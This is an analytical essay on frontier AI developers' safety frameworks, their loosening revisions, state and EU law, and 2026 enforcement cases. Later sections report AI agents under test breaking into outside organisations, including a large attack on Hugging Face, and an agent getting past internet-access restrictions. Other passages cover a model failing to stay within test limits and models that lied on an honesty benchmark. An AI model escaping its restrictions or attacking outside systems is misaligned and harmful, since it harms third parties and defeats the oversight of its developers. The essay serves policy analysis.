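The testing organisation METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI published its own in December, calling it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, the month in which sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to write one. Twelve companies had written frameworks by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

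A framework is mostly a set of promises that, once a model crosses a threshold, the developer will add safeguards or wait until they are ready. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the company could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. Leaving the higher levels undefined was reasonable in 2023, but it postponed the hardest decisions until the company had more to lose from them.

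The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

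These thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than numbers, so careful people could disagree about whether a model's help is "meaningful", and in each case the company decides.

| | Anthropic, version 3 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them | The company, with an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company |
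| Who tests | Company staff, with outsiders as the company sees fit | Company staff, with outsiders as the company sees fit | Company staff, with outsiders as the company sees fit |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation | An internal governance body |
| If rivals are less careful | No duty to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Some measures are only recommendations to the whole industry |

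The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the policy, somewhat like a member of Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA could overrule Boeing's unit, but no public body can overrule Anthropic's officer. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate.

### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic originally promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. In 2024 it still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (quoted in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

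The early revisions kept the pledge but changed how the company would apply it. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that the most accurate ones changed too often to fix beforehand. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It said the short interval between full rounds of testing had led to rushed work, and doubled the maximum from three months to six. That explanation is plausible, and few companies publish their own lapses, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had just missed.

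Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025. Its level 3 security standard is supposed to prevent theft of a model, but it already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic called a minor revision. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3. Anthropic may well have been right that no firm could fully guard against such insiders, but it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

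Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now has to delay a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every rival that will soon have one has good protections and that Anthropic's are weaker. If several companies are racing with poor safeguards, the policy does not require a delay. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

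The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For a model that could help a skilled team make new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry use protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as level 3, which it designed against people with basic technical training.

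Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, but this did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the company thought that a single firm might be unable to meet the highest levels of security. It added that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

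The last argument is serious, because a bank that holds far more capital than its competitors also loses business. But bank supervisors dealt with that problem by imposing common minimums, while Anthropic relaxed its own. The company seems to see the difference, since it wrote that third parties governing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

The weaker promise may also produce more honest testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. If crossing a threshold no longer halts the company, its staff have less reason to deny that a model has crossed one. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge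 when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if its rivals' models are equally dangerous. The public may therefore learn more about the danger but have less assurance that the company will act on it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the research threshold and the published version omits important information. Company insiders judge both conditions, and no Anthropic model met them in February. Outside reviewers may publish criticism freely, apart from confidential details. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer, so not every revision has loosened the policy. The company had reached version 3.4 by July.

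### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to loosen its requirements quietly, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) described the clause as a sign of growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

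OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. As part of this change, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, arguing that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Under the first version, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society would have to deal with much of this risk but thought that this did not excuse OpenAI.

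Clauses that tie a company's safeguards to those of its rivals could reinforce each other. If one developer releases a model with weak protection against cyberattacks, OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards. Anthropic would then see two rivals with weaker protections and have no duty to delay. All three companies would be less safe than before, even though each had kept to its framework.

### What binding rules leave to the developer

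Lawmakers mostly turned the companies' own practice into law. CSIS compared state bills on frontier AI and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did had passed. This saved legislators from writing technical standards, but it also meant that the laws started from rules the companies had written for themselves.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official can refuse the change. Gallagher compares the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation, then $730 billion, a ratio equivalent to fining a person worth $100,000 about 14 cents.

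New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill required an outside audit, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, CSIS reports. The law also creates an office for AI developers within the state's financial regulator, which could eventually build some of the expertise that other states lack. Of the three, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit.

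The European Union gives developers less freedom. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, must comply in some other way. Those that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They report to the European Commission, which can order a company to withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

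The developer still chooses its own tiers under the Code, and the Commission does not have to approve the framework before release. The EU comes closer than any American state to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because a public body receives the company's rules and can impose large penalties if it finds them too weak.

Companies have responded by writing a separate document for the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a similar document for California and the EU. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. A company might sensibly keep its legal promises narrow, because ambitious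 ones expose it to more lawsuits. But this means California's Attorney General can most easily enforce the least demanding promises.

A binding rule can also restore a risk category that a company has dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and a year after the removal, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included a tier for harmful manipulation.

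### The Joint Commitment

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes it at length, each company promised to do four things:

- Monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
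- Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
- Set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The commitment goes further than SB 53 and RAISE in one respect, because it includes an outside audit, which neither law requires. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the commitment does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control may well pass. The signatories said they would meet to agree on standards, and that it might later make sense to turn the commitment into law.

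President Trump called the AI developers' safety commitment "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball pointed out that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with wrongdoing but left out the FTC, which can punish companies for breaking public promises. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment a start.

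### What OpenAI did when its tests came back

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that developers can apply their own rules when doing so is expensive. After several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

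OpenAI largely did that. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. On a run that uses $500 million of computing, that would be another $100 million. On 1 September OpenAI formally classed Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

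No law required any of these decisions, and a company that only wanted to sell its models could have found reasons to go ahead. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra less than three weeks after finding that another of its models had attacked an outside company, when a lenient finding would have been hard to justify. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework as soon as a model approached the top level. Anthropic, too, had rewritten its policy before its models reached the undefined levels. Companies should update their rules when they learn something new, but both firms did so when the old rules were about to become burdensome.

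### When models under test reached outside systems

In several incidents in 2026, models broke into or contacted systems outside the companies that were testing or training them. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face disclosed on the 16th. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI has admitted that it was not monitoring the model, according to The Next Web.

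On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. The same month, OpenAI found that an agent in a training run had got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

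The companies reported these incidents, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate the most serious one, but neither company's framework had prevented them. Frameworks mainly cover what a model could help a criminal do after release, while these incidents happened before release, under the supervision of the people responsible for measuring the danger.

SB 53 might not cover incidents like these either. It requires reports of a loss of control that causes death or injury, or of a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside both categories. Duball reports that the attack on Hugging Face has led to a class action in California, where the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying its agents acted on their own.

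### Drift in the rules more than the numbers

Karnofsky's account suggests that AI developers face some pressure to understate what their models can do, as one would expect given that banks lowered the risk estimates that set their own capital requirements. However, the better-documented cases are of a different kind.

In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Under OpenAI's framework, the rating seemed to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

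xAI had an even clearer rule. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model with a score of 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. One score just below a limit proves little, but a regulator who saw several would have reason to look at how the company ran the test.

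In both cases the company published an unwelcome result and then read its own rule narrowly. A German bank could not reinterpret the consequences of its estimate in this way, because the Basel Committee's formula fixed them. AI developers interpret both their test results and what their rules require in response, so they have less reason to misreport the results. A regulator that checked only the results would therefore miss much of the drift in how developers apply their rules.

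Some evidence points against drift. Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards in 2025 without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI lost weeks of training because of its finding on Astra. Two such decisions are too few to rule out drift, but they are more than would be expected if developers simply followed their self-interest.

### Updates that escaped testing

The 737 MAX crashes suggested that reviewers would overlook changes a firm treats as minor. Google gave a fairly clear example in February 2026. Its framework calls for new safety tests when an update materially improves performance. The updated Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 more than doubled the older model's score on a difficult reasoning test, but when Google released it, a spokesperson said the older model's safety tests still applied. Google later said it had run further tests. A week after the release, it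 published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

The Deep Think case shows that a company can choose whether to call a release a "new model" or an "update", much as Boeing chose to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The label can determine how much testing the public hears about. Nobody has shown that the update was dangerous.

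The incidents with models under test fit the prediction less well, because the models were unreleased and the trouble did not come through a small change to an approved product. The closer parallel with Boeing is that employees raised concerns. OpenAI employees had warned about the security of its testing months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball summarises, but their warnings did not lead to better checks in time.

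### Tests that outsiders wrote

Gallagher could challenge Google and xAI largely because independent researchers had created both the reasoning test and MASK, and anybody could compare the published scores with the companies' promises. This gives some support to the lesson of the FDA's antidepressant files, that a firm's evidence is more reliable when somebody else has set the test in advance.

Anthropic's biology threshold had no such test. Its staff found the evidence ambiguous, outsiders had even less evidence to judge by, and the company has not set its tests in advance since 2024. It has a reasonable excuse, because a fixed test of a fast-changing ability can soon become useless. But drug companies face a similar problem, and they ask the FDA to agree to a change before they see the results. An AI developer could make a similar arrangement with an outside body.

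Precise promises make it easier to catch a company breaking them. METR notes that xAI's framework relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others. Critics caught xAI breaking its rule partly because the rule contained a number. A developer that promised only to consider "meaningful" risks could release an equally dishonest model without breaking its word. Companies that see this will have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, unless a law such as the EU Code requires measurable ones.

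### What outsiders could see

In 2026, American officials tested what companies chose to share, as we would expect if public checking depends on legal access. By June the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to CSIS, but all of them were voluntary. Hugging Face could report an intrusion because it controlled the systems that the agents had entered, but no official could similarly see what was happening inside OpenAI's tests.

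Access may improve from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and Representative Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Committees can subpoena documents and executives. They could then compare what a company's staff wrote about a model with what the company published, but they have few people who could test the model itself.
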